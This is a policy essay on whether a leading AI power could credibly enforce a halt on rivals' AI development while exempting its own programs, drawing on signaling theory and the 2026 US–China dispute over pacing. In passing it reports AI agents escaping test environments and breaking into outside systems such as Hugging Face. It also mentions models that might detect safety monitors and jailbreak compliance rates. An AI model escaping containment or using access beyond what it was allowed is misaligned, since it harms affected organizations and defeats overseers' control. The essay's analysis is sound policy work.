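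Only the equal ceiling removes the lead, and it would require the leader to switch off 80 of its 90 units and the rival none. If the ceiling were instead set at 50 units each, the leader would still have five times as much compute as its rival. The rival would need another 40 units to catch up, which it might never get if the leader also controlled the sale of chips. A ceiling of 100 units each would constrain neither side for now.

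A compromise would let each side add the same amount. If both added 10 units a year, the ratio of the leader's stock to the rival's would fall from 9 to 5 in the first year and to about 3.7 in the second, while the difference stayed at 80 units. The leader would not have to give up any chips for the rival to gain in relative terms.

Leaders rarely accept equal limits that cost them their lead. Mahmood points out that the SALT II, START and New START agreements set identical limits for the two nuclear superpowers, which were already roughly equal. He knows of no agreement between two states of unequal strength that took away the leader's overall advantage in a critical technology. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is perhaps the closest case, because Britain, long the leading naval power, accepted the same battleship tonnage as the United States. But the United States could have outbuilt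 Britain if the race had continued.

### Why slowing down may cost the leader little

Parrack, writing for the research organization Forethought, argued that the compute gap gives the United States room for pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI below the fastest possible speed. Amodei and other technology leaders had called for pacing in September. In Parrack's version, a government might cap the compute that labs use for research while letting them keep deploying their existing models.

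Suppose the United States has 90 units of compute and China has 10, and China spends 5 on research and uses the other 5 to run AI systems in its economy and armed forces. The United States could match Chinese research with 5 units and have 85 left. It could then run 17 times as much AI as China, which is the figure Parrack gives. If it spent 10 units on research, twice as much as China, it would still have 80 left, enough to run 16 times as much AI.

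Parrack concludes that America's main advantage is its lead of years in compute, rather than its lead of a few months in research. Parrack addresses the argument to people worried about American security. It may well persuade them, because it shows that they could have slower research, more safety work and a large lead together.

China would see the same sums differently. Equal research budgets would benefit China too, by reducing the danger that either country builds something it cannot control. But China would then face a country with 17 times as much AI at work, including in its military. China could accept such terms if it mainly feared an American accident, but they would not reduce American power if that was its main concern.

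### Matching the exemption to the danger

A consistency test can show whether an enforcer's exemption for its own programs fits its stated reason for the halt. The test compares the danger the enforcer names with the danger the spared programs pose. The exemption is consistent only if those programs differ from the forbidden ones in some way that affects the named danger.

| Stated danger | Does the enforcer's own program carry it? | What could justify sparing it |
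|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Yes, unless its safeguards are better | Evidence of better safeguards |
| Theft of a model by terrorists | Yes, unless its security is better | Evidence of better security |
| Attack or repression by a particular government | Only if the enforcer's government might do the same | Trust in that government |

An enforcer's exemption for its own programs is hardest to justify when the halt is meant to prevent loss of control, because continuing to build the same kind of system undercuts its reason for stopping others. The enforcer might answer that its laboratories are more careful. That difference would be relevant, but it supports a rule that any developer meeting the same standard of care may resume work, including one in the rival state.

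The evidence about who is more careful is mixed. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, reported that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cited an American government test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are troubling, but the test measured how easily people can misuse a model, not whether its developers can control it.

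American labs had serious failures of control in 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and the company has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents, according to Parrack. Mascellino also lists incidents at Anthropic and Meta. An American enforcer therefore could not assume that its own labs were safe. These incidents do not show that Chinese labs are safer, since American labs may have more capable agents or be more willing to report what goes wrong.

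The risk of theft raises a similar problem. Anthropic objects that Chinese labs often release the parameters of powerful models, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. But Parrack warns that American labs are not on course to protect their models from a determined foreign state. A model stolen from an American lab could end up in the same hands as one a Chinese lab released.

An exemption can be coherent when the danger is what a particular government would do with AI. A halt can then stop that government and spare another, much as a country may let its police carry weapons that it forbids to others. But only those who trust the exempt state will find the exemption convincing.

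An enforcer therefore has a reason to cite a danger that everyone shares, such as loss of control, even if its actual worry is its rival's intentions. The test would show that the stated reason differs from the actual one.

### The need for strength

The strongest arguments for letting the leader continue come from people who want democracies to stay ahead in AI. Anthropic and Amodei defended export controls and a democratic lead, and neither proposed a halt that exempts its enforcer. But an exempt enforcer would probably give similar reasons. Anthropic also has a stake in export controls, since it competes with the Chinese labs they hold back.

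One reason to spare the enforcer's own programs is that an enforcer that stopped its own work might fall behind a hidden project and lose the power to enforce anything. Anthropic believes that talks with China on safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage in capability. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped chip smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centers and the distillation of American models.

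This argument supports keeping the means of enforcement, most of which the leader already has. If the leader stopped training new frontier models, it would still have its chips, intelligence services, existing models and control over chip exports.

A hidden project might nonetheless find a better method and overtake a leader that had stopped. How soon depends on the project's size. Suppose a rival working at full speed would need eight months to catch up with the stopped leader. By the square-root relation, a secret project with a tenth of the rival's compute would work about a third as fast and need about 25 months. This is only a rough estimate, and a lucky discovery could shorten the time. Still, it suggests that the leader could stop without being overtaken if it watched for secret projects, could detect one within a year or so, and kept a team ready to resume.

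The argument also leaves open how much strength is enough. In Anthropic's favorable scenario for 2028, the American lead is 12 to 24 months and still growing. Mahmood reports that American policymakers want a lead of up to two years before they negotiate with China. They hope China would then settle quickly to avoid worse terms later. China might instead conclude that a country that has spent two years building a lead does not intend to bargain it away.

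### The need for frontier models in safety research

Some failures appear only in capable models, so researchers may be unable to study them in weaker ones. A method for monitoring AI agents, for example, might work well until a model is capable enough to detect it. If every frontier project stopped, this research might stall, and nobody would learn when it was safe to resume.

The best objection is that the need for safety research justifies sparing much less than the leader would want to keep. Safety researchers can learn a great deal from models that already exist. If they need a stronger one, a single research project would be enough, so the halt would not have to spare several companies competing for customers or a military program. The project would not have to belong to the enforcer either, since several governments could run it together and share the results.

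Research also has dangers. According to Mascellino, in the cases that Anthropic disclosed, its models reached other organizations' systems from the environments where the company was evaluating them. Defenders of the research can fairly reply that it is better to discover such behavior in a test than in a product, but this is true only if the test environment is secure.

An exemption for safety research would be credible if it limited the size of the model, banned selling it or giving it to the armed forces, and gave foreign scientists access. If the leader refused these conditions, others could reasonably suspect that the research was a cover for staying ahead.

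### Democracies as safer holders

The remaining argument is about who should have powerful AI if someone must. Anthropic points out that authoritarian governments have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could remove this limit. It says the Chinese government already uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents, and expects a Chinese lead to strengthen repression elsewhere. It also argues that a comfortable lead would relieve the pressure of a close race, which makes companies rush out new models and governments hesitate to regulate them.

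Amodei makes a similar case and expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power. He compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The coalition he proposes would coordinate safety rules, share AI's economic benefits among its members and defend them, partly with classified AI compute. It would start with democracies and gradually admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

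The argument about repression is serious, and it does not depend on democracies being faultless. People can vote a democratic government out and challenge it in court. If one state had to have the most powerful AI, many people who distrust the United States might still prefer it to China.

But these protections mostly belong to a democracy's own citizens. Brazilians and Indonesians cannot vote in American elections, and American leaders have not presented their lead as something they hold in trust for others. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* describes the administration's strategy as a plan to keep the country dominant in AI. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump increasingly treats that dominance as central to his legacy.

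Amodei himself warns that a democracy could turn AI against its own people. A government might use automated drones that would obey unlawful orders, or analyze commercially available data to learn its citizens' private thoughts. He wants to ban fully autonomous weapons at home, stop agencies from buying personal data for mass analysis, and require similar safeguards from every coalition member. American law, he says, still allows agencies to buy such data, so the United States does not yet meet the standard he would set for others. The National reports that the administration pressed Anthropic to remove protections from its technology and the company refused. This suggests that the exempt government may not want the limits that would make it trustworthy.

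The claim that a lead would relieve pressure is plausible, but the leader would have to use the lead to slow down. In Anthropic's favorable scenario, American labs in 2028 are still releasing models that greatly improve on earlier ones. The lead gives democracies time to set rules for AI, but the paper does not commit American labs to using any of that time for a pause.

### The Manhattan Trap

Some critics think a bid for a decisive lead would defeat its own purpose. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the proposal that the United States should race to build superintelligence before China does. They grant its two main assumptions: that superintelligence would give whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. They argue that these assumptions make the race extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

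- A rival that fears for its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project first, much as Hendrycks and colleagues expect.
- A system able to defeat a great power's military could also destroy the country that built it if its developers lost control. Racing makes this more likely, because it leaves less time for safety work.
- If the developers did keep control, whoever directed the system would have immense power at home, probably too much for democratic checks to contain.

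Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war: the rival does not realize what is at stake, does not know about the project, or believes it can win. A halt that exempted the enforcer's own projects would make all three unlikely. The enforcer would have to explain to the world why advanced AI is so dangerous, and the rival would know that the enforcer's projects were continuing. The rival would also know that it could not win, because the enforcer had stopped it from competing.

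They also argue that the situation is a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma, and the difference matters for self-exemption. Suppose a state in a trust dilemma values the outcomes as follows: 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 1 if it holds back while the other races. If it thinks the other side will hold back with probability *q*, it does better to hold back too when

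4*q* + (1 − *q*) > 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which means *q* > 1/2.

If the enforcer exempts its own programs, the rival learns that *q* is zero. A rival that would have held back voluntarily then has a reason to continue in secret, so the exemption creates some of the resistance that the enforcer must overcome.

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint only 3, so each side does better to race whatever the other does. An enforcer that exempted itself would then do no extra harm, because its rival would cheat anyway. Mahmood thinks governments and companies are in this position now. Katzke and Futerman disagree because, given what could happen to the winner, they do not think winning alone is better than everyone holding back. Someone who expects a democratic victory to go well could reasonably think it is.

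A defender of the democratic lead could also reply that the trap applies only to a race for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without such a race, and Anthropic says the competition has no finish line. Amodei would have more trouble using that reply, because his comparison of Marines with swordsmen describes something very close to a decisive advantage. A rival that believed him would have reason to act before the gap reached three years.

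Katzke and Futerman are less convincing about the alternative. They expect that inspectors could verify a ban because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and play no part in the wider economy. But in 2026 the companies with the most advanced models also sell them to businesses and armed forces, so an inspector might struggle to tell a forbidden project from an ordinary product.

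### Ryan's objection to a closed coalition

Jordan Ryan criticizes Amodei's essay on different grounds in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Toda Peace Institute, 2026). Ryan supports the essay's proposals for testing and blocking dangerous models at home. But he objects that Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons and then proposes a closed group of friendly states, whereas the NPT and its safeguards included rivals.

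Ryan argues that inspectors need to see any place where an AI disaster might begin, including places outside the coalition, because the disaster would cross borders. Governments are also more likely to obey rules they helped write. He notes that developing countries appear in the essay only as recipients of benefits, although their hospitals and computer networks may be the least able to withstand an attack.

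Amodei would presumably answer that the coalition is open to newcomers. That is true in principle, and starting with allies is probably faster than waiting for everyone to agree. But a new member would have to accept standards the founders had written, and the founders would presumably judge whether it met them. China could not join without renouncing AI-powered repression. That is a reasonable demand, but making it a condition for safety cooperation would exclude the country whose projects most concern the coalition.

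The nuclear precedent is also less favorable to Ryan than he suggests. Nearly every country joined the NPT even though it let five members keep their nuclear weapons, so broad membership does not rule out a self-exemption. The treaty did give the other members a forum to complain about the exemption and press for its end, which a country outside Amodei's coalition would not have.

Ryan accepts that verification is difficult. In 2001, after a decade of negotiations, the United States rejected a draft system for verifying the ban on biological weapons. He concludes that governments should start designing a verification system for AI now, through the United Nations, and that a body broader than any one coalition should have the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

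The US government does not currently want what Ryan proposes. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) records that the head of the American delegation spoke in February of rejecting global governance of AI. This position makes Ryan's proposal unlikely to succeed soon, but it also weakens the case for exempting the United States, which would be asking other countries to accept its judgment of their projects while refusing to accept anyone else's judgment of its own.

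## Which actions would reveal the enforcer's aim

To work out why a state stopped a rival's AI project, another government can ask what that state would have done if it had a different aim. Political scientists study this kind of inference as signaling, mostly in arms races and military crises. It is easiest to follow with two imaginary enforcers: a safety-seeker, which would give up its lead to prevent a catastrophe, and a dominance-seeker, which wants hegemony and uses safety as a pretext. Real governments may fall anywhere in between.

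### What makes an action convincing

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for leaders to make other states believe them. They can sink costs by paying for something up front, such as mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by committing themselves so publicly that voters will punish them if they don't follow through. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Fearon was puzzled that the model's logic against bluffing does not seem to hold in every real case.

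As Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, a signal has to leave a dishonest sender worse off, but it need not harm an honest one. For example, a government that means to keep a promise loses nothing by inviting punishment for breaking it.

Suppose that being trusted is worth *B* to the enforcer, because other states will then help with the halt instead of resisting it. An action costs a safety-seeker *s* and a dominance-seeker *d*. Only the safety-seeker will take the action if

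*s* < *B* < *d*.

Let *B* be 10, in arbitrary units. A safety-seeker that stopped its own frontier projects might lose 6 in income and research. A dominance-seeker might lose 25, because it would also lose a chance of hegemony. Only the safety-seeker would stop, since its loss is smaller than *B*. Both would give 6 to poorer countries, so that gift wouldn't reveal the enforcer's aim.

An enforcer that seeks dominance may value trust more than one that seeks safety. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive AI lead to destroy them. They note that any state heading for such a lead wants to avoid a preventive attack, but an aggressive state gains more by avoiding one because it can then dominate everyone else. If trust is worth 10 to an enforcer seeking safety and 30 to one seeking dominance,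 the one seeking dominance will accept a loss of 25 to earn trust by stopping its own projects and waiting, while the one seeking safety will not.

It therefore matters whether the enforcer loses something regardless of what it does later, or only if it breaks its word. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied four kinds of costly signal to AI in 2023, and Patell and Guest use the same four.

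| Kind of cost | When the enforcer pays | Example in an AI halt | Would it deter a dominance-seeker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Compensating the rival's companies | No, if trust is worth more than the payment |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Funding an inspectorate every year | No, for the same reason, unless the inspectors find something |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | Promising in public to stop its own projects | Only if the punishment exceeds the gain from cheating |
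| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | Depositing assets that it forfeits by cheating | Only if the forfeit exceeds the gain from cheating |

### Building trust in stages

Fearon's examples mostly concern leaders who want to show that they will fight. An enforcer with good intentions has the opposite task, which political scientists call reassurance. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

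Kydd developed the model further in a 2005 book, and Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested it in a laboratory in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Two states interact twice, and neither knows the other's aim. A trustworthy state gets a payoff of 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other's cooperation. These two payoffs are reversed for an untrustworthy state. Either type gets 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if it cooperates alone.

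The stakes in the first round are *a* times those in the second. Let *t* be the probability, at the start, that the other state is trustworthy. With these payoffs, and *t* below one half, trustworthy states cooperate in the first round and untrustworthy ones do not if

2*t* < *a* < 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*).

If the stakes are lower, an untrustworthy state can gain by cooperating in the first round and exploiting its partner in the second. If they are higher, even a trustworthy state won't risk cooperating. When *t* is one third, *a* must lie between about 0.67 and 2, but when *t* is 10%, *a* must lie between 0.2 and 0.25. Kydd concluded that a suitable first step always exists, however little the two states trust each other, but that the range becomes very narrow when trust is very low.

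Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play this game for money. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first round mattered least, and nearly 85% when it mattered most. Cooperation was thus better evidence of good intentions when more was at stake, as Kydd had predicted. But distrust hindered cooperation more than the model predicts. When players started with a one-third chance of having a trustworthy partner, pairs of trustworthy players failed to cooperate in the second round 60% to 80% of the time, even when the stakes in the first round were moderate.

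An enforcer might start by suspending its own largest AI training runs for six months, which would be a sacrifice but would not leave it exposed for long. But Kydd's model assumes that both sides choose freely. A rival that has lost its chips cannot earn trust by stopping, so an enforced halt removes one way the two states could have reassured each other.

### How far an action should move an observer

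Suppose an observer initially thinks the enforcer is equally likely to be a safety-seeker or a dominance-seeker. After the enforcer acts, the observer can update that belief with Bayes' rule. With even starting odds, the new probability that the enforcer seeks safety is the share of safety-seekers that would take that action, divided by the sum of the shares for both types. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

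| Action | Safety-seekers that would do it | Dominance-seekers that would do it | Belief in safety aim if it acts | Belief in safety aim if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States its good intentions | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Stops its own comparable projects | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Strikes a dangerous rival | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

A strike could require far greater sacrifice from the enforcer than a speech and still reveal less about its aim. Safety-seekers and dominance-seekers both have reason to strike a rival that is dangerous and competitive. The enforcer's treatment of a competitor whose project is safe would be more informative. If 90% of safety-seekers and 40% of dominance-seekers would leave such a project alone, an observer who sees the enforcer do so should raise their belief that it seeks safety from 50% to 69%.

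Yoder describes a similar problem in identifying the motive for a state's action. China's claims in the South China Sea could reflect an interest in natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity, and some of these would threaten the United States much more than others. A state with hostile aims will claim the motive that worries others least. An enforcer that wants hegemony would likewise claim to be acting for safety.

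How an enforcer goes about a strike may reveal more about its aim than the strike itself. Thompson (2006), in *Coercion Through IOs*, argues that powerful states often take coercive policies to international organizations because doing so gives foreign leaders and publics information about the states' intentions. The organization has to be neutral, meaning that its members want different things. Approval from states that would lose from American hegemony would be better evidence of American intentions than approval from American allies.

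Observers with different histories can still disagree after seeing the same action. An observer who initially saw a 10% chance that the enforcer sought safety would raise that estimate only to 31% after seeing it stop its own projects. The same evidence may also change some people's minds more than others'. *The Price of Peace* (2020) found that a costly signal most changed the minds of those who least needed reassuring, which drove opinions further apart.

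An observer should also be careful about what it infers when an enforcer makes no reassuring gesture. Yoder explains that honest states often hold back from such gestures because cutting their forces or depending on others makes them vulnerable. Suppose an observer thinks an enforcer is equally likely to seek safety or dominance. Suppose also that only 30% of safety-seekers would stop their own AI projects, because they fear a secret program elsewhere, and that 5% of dominance-seekers would. If the enforcer stopped, the observer's belief that it seeks safety would rise from 50% to 86%, but if it carried on, that belief would fall only to 42%.

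### What other states could watch for

An enforcer could take several actions that a dominance-seeker would rather avoid, though each is easy to imitate. They are listed roughly by how well they would show, when other states must decide whether to help, whether the enforcer seeks dominance.

**Stopping its own equivalent work** is the best test of the enforcer's aim, because it gives up what a dominance-seeker wants. But a dominance-seeker might willingly freeze the race while it was ahead. It could also stop training new models but keep buying chips, or suspend a project that was failing anyway. Patell and Guest add that the technologies an AI system invents can be used against a rival without the system itself, so existing models might go on designing weapons throughout the halt. Stopping is more convincing if it covers the research and chip purchases that would widen the lead and lasts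 as long as the rival's halt.

**Opening its projects to inspection.** An enforcer that seeks dominance risks exposure if it admits inspectors. One that seeks safety also takes a risk, since visitors could learn how to build more capable models, and it may honestly refuse to show them everything. An enforcer could fake openness by picking friendly inspectors or by opening one laboratory and hiding another. It could also show inspectors a model trained to refuse military requests and then retrain a copy to accept them. Patell and Guest note that anyone who has a model's parameters can undo such training at little cost. Inspectors therefore need to be able to choose where they go and to check which version of a model is in use.

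**Stopping its allies' projects.** An enforcer that stops an ally's dangerous project is probably not choosing its targets by hostility alone. But it may only want its allies to depend on it, as Washington may have when it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their nuclear weapons programs. Stopping an ally's project that strengthens the enforcer, for example by supplying its military with models, would reveal more. Even then, an enforcer seeking dominance could pass the test while giving up little, by closing an ally's weakest project or by closing a strong one and quietly hiring its researchers.

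**Sharing the benefits.** A state that had stopped others from building advanced AI could give them medicines, research or income from its own. Patell and Guest suggest that visible work on shared problems such as disease might make American progress less alarming. But sharing would also suit a state seeking dominance, since the recipients would come to depend on it. A sum that looks generous today could be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. Benefits that the enforcer cannot take back, such as a published vaccine design, are better evidence that it isn't seeking dominance than benefits it can withdraw, such as a subscription.

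**Lifting the halt when the danger passes.** Letting a safe competitor resume might reveal as much about the enforcer's aim as halting its own development would, but other states would see it only at the end. The target has to judge earlier whether the enforcer will lift the halt, in order to decide whether complying is worthwhile. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) uses the bargaining over Iran's nuclear program to show that even severe and believable threats can fail if the target doesn't believe that complying will prevent the punishment. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) explains that a target may also fear that its concessions will expose it to new demands. For example, an AI developer that opened its laboratory to prove it had fixed a fault might reveal something else for the enforcer to object to.

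An enforcer seeking dominance could also lift the halt, but only after the rival was too far behind to matter, or while keeping the same chips under embargo for some other reason. Publishing the conditions for release before imposing the halt makes the enforcer's promise to lift it easier to check. If the enforcer then changes those conditions whenever the rival comes close to meeting them, other states can draw a conclusion about its aim without waiting to see whether the halt is lifted.

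An enforcer that passed two of these tests would deserve more trust than one that passed only one. If stopping its own work had raised the observer's belief to 80%, passing another test with the same four-to-one ratio would raise it to 94%, provided the two tests were independent. They probably are not, because a dominance-seeker patient enough to fake one is likely to fake both, so the second test should raise the observer's belief by less.

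### Secret programs

The 80% figure for an enforcer that stops its own projects holds only if the observer can tell whether it really stopped. Suppose that 20% of dominance-seekers would stop and another 40% would close their known projects while continuing in secret. To an observer who cannot tell these two groups apart, 60% of dominance-seekers would appear to stop, so the observer's belief rises only to 57%. If inspectors would catch three-quarters of the secret projects, a clean report raises that belief to about 73%.

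Checking for secret AI systems is hard because the observer needs proof that none exist. According to Patell and Guest, an adversary would have to believe both that the AI systems it knows about are harmless and that there are no powerful ones it does not know about. Ruling out hidden data centers might require tracking large amounts of compute across the United States, which an American government might resist even if it had nothing to hide.

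### Temptation that grows with the lead

The enforcer can sincerely promise not to use its lead to dominate others, yet find the promise no longer worth keeping once its rivals have stopped. Suppose breaking the promise would lose the enforcer trade and alliances worth 10. Dominating its rivals is worth only 5 at first, because they can resist, so the penalty deters it. After they have stood still for several years, dominating them is worth 30, and the same penalty is no longer enough to deter it.

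Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Yoder finds it in the history of rising states, which behave well while they are weak whether or not they intend to keep doing so. In the early 2000s, China cooperated with American-led institutions, but it would have done the same if its aims were hostile, to keep growing without opposition. In an enforced AI halt, the enforcer is the rising state, and the halt helps it rise.

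Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained. The experimental evidence is mixed. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment in which the prospect of such punishment made assurances more believable, but Yoder cites others in which such punishment was weaker than for threats, or absent.

Material penalties could replace public anger as a deterrent. Patell and Guest propose an escrow in which the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control. It could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitments. They see serious problems, since a politically acceptable deposit may be too small to deter a state about to gain enormous power, and that state might take the chips back by force. The host would have to act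 quickly, but the escrow would at least give the enforcer a second target to deal with.

### Governments that change their aims

Even perfect knowledge of the present government's aims would be of limited use, because a halt might outlast that government and new officials may want different things. The same officials may also become more ambitious as they get closer to dominance. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem.

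Suppose an observer is 80% confident that the enforcer seeks safety, and that each year a safety-seeking government has a 10% chance of turning into a dominance-seeking one. For simplicity, assume the reverse never happens. The observer's confidence should fall to about 52% after four years and 34% after eight, even if nothing suspicious has happened.

Regular contact can renew the evidence, but a new government could still reverse everything its predecessor did. A law is harder to reverse, so Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. They also suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint. They admit this may be weak on its own, because nobody has held this much power before and a past record may not predict how someone would use it. In a nuclear halt, the enforcer could take a similarly lasting step by dismantling a plant instead of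 promising not to run it. An AI enforcer has fewer such options because it cannot make its researchers forget how to train a model.

Other states may not need permanent reassurance, because they might expect to catch up or doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think that under such realistic uncertainty, a modest increase in confidence might be enough to avert a preventive war.

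### Can great powers read each other's intentions?

In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, the political scientist Sebastian Rosato (2014) argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behavior is a reliable guide to its intentions. He gives his reasons in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, an International Security policy brief based on the article. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them. Great powers rarely disarm enough to prove their intentions, because doing so would leave them vulnerable. Joining institutions proves little, because the institutions cannot punish them. Their intentions may also change with a new leader or a new technology.

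In *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015), Glaser, Kydd and colleagues debated the article with Rosato. One reply, which follows from Kydd's model, is that if trustworthy states take some action more often than untrustworthy ones, a rational observer cannot ignore it and assume the worst. Yoder and Haynes accept this reply, but after their experiment they think the pessimists may still be right about how people actually behave. *In the Eye of the Beholder*, which examines how Carter and Reagan judged the Soviet Union and how Britain judged Nazi Germany, likewise found that leaders sometimes disregard costly signals in favor of vivid impressions.

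The two sides also disagree about the end of the Cold War. Kydd used his model to interpret Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West. In a later book, Rosato argued that even then the Soviet Union and the United States continued to mistrust each other and struggle for advantage. Both could be partly right, since a state can become less suspicious of another and still compete with it.

Rosato's argument is convincing against anyone who hopes for certainty, but a third country doesn't need certainty to decide whether to help with a halt. Suppose it gains 4 from helping a safety-seeker and loses 6 from helping a dominance-seeker. It should help if it is more than 60% confident that the enforcer seeks safety. Evidence that raises its confidence from 50% to 80% would change its decision, even though it would still have a one-in-five chance of being wrong. A country that would lose its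 independence under the enforcer's hegemony might put the loss at 36 instead of 6. It would then need to be more than 90% confident, and Rosato's pessimism would be a good guide.

Yoder, who thinks reassurance is difficult but possible, describes how a wary state can get better evidence of a rising power's aims. It can keep up limited opposition however well that power behaves, so that a deceiver gains less by pretending. Other states might, for example, keep their own chip industries going during a halt. If that cut the value of trust from 30 to 20 for a dominance-seeker, it would no longer give up 25 to stop its own projects, and stopping would again be convincing evidence that the enforcer was not seeking dominance.

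### The accuser's own interest

A lagging state targeted by a halt also gains if other countries see the halt as a bid for hegemony, because they may then sell it chips or refuse to join the sanctions. It would make that accusation whether or not it was true, so the accusation is no stronger evidence than the enforcer's own statement of good intent. If 95% of such states would accuse an enforcer seeking hegemony and 90% would accuse one seeking safety, an observer who thought the two aims equally likely should raise the probability it assigns to hegemony from 50% to about 51%.

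The target has a further reason to exaggerate. Yoder explains that a state bargaining over something it wants will try to appear more determined and further from agreement than it is, to win concessions. A government that describes a halt as an intolerable attack on its sovereignty may be trying to get better terms. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is, and even specialists differ over how to read official Chinese statements. In *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), some contributors object to treating such statements as proof that Beijing's intentions have not changed, and point instead to its clashes with its neighbors.

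An accusation that a halt is a pretext deserves more weight when the accuser risks something by making it or has little to gain from it. An ally that relies on the enforcer for protection takes such a risk, and a state with no AI industry has little to gain from defending the target's. The target could be more persuasive by giving details that others can check, such as the location of a project exempted from the halt, or by offering to open its laboratory to the same inspectors it wants the enforcer to admit.

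## The 2026 dispute over slowing AI while restricting China

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, called for slower AI development and continued limits on chip sales to China in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Later that month, Chinese state media accused the United States of using safety as a pretext.

Amodei cited dangers that everyone shares but asked for restrictions on China alone, as a leading AI power enforcing a halt on its rivals probably would. His plan was not an enforced halt, however. He cannot grant or refuse an export license, the US government had not adopted the plan, and he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress."

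### The September proposal

Alarm about AI had been growing for months. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help control the industry's pace, according to Hajdari (2026) in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic, saying that AI could cause human extinction and that the leading labs were not acting responsibly. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, treats his announcement as the start of the public argument.

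Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its next generation, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and he thought this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet. He believed an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

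Amodei proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier AI company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult.
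3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

He also wanted Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world." In the essay he wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI."

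Anthropic had supported chip controls long before it proposed a slowdown. In a 2025 submission to the US government, it credited the first Trump administration's controls with helping to establish American leadership in AI, and asked for more. The events of 2026 therefore did not lead Amodei to support the controls, though they may have given him another reason to want them. Karpf also points out that in September Anthropic was ahead of other AI companies and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that left every company in its current place would have suited it.

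### How China responded

The Foreign Ministry responded mildly. On September 14 its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. He did not accuse Amodei of trying to contain China, and he did not offer to slow down Chinese labs.

In a related dispute, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's Commerce Ministry soon called the charge groundless and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly in AI, ABC News reports.

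In an editorial on September 13, the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of measures to contain China. Before Amodei published it, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV had warned that safety talks with Washington could become another attempt to hold back China's technological rise, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). Such outlets may indicate what officials think, but an editorial does not commit the government to a policy.

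The Global Times also quoted Chinese experts in Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, said Americans assume other countries will do to them what they would do to others. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, said a leader wants everyone else to slow down when staying ahead becomes harder.

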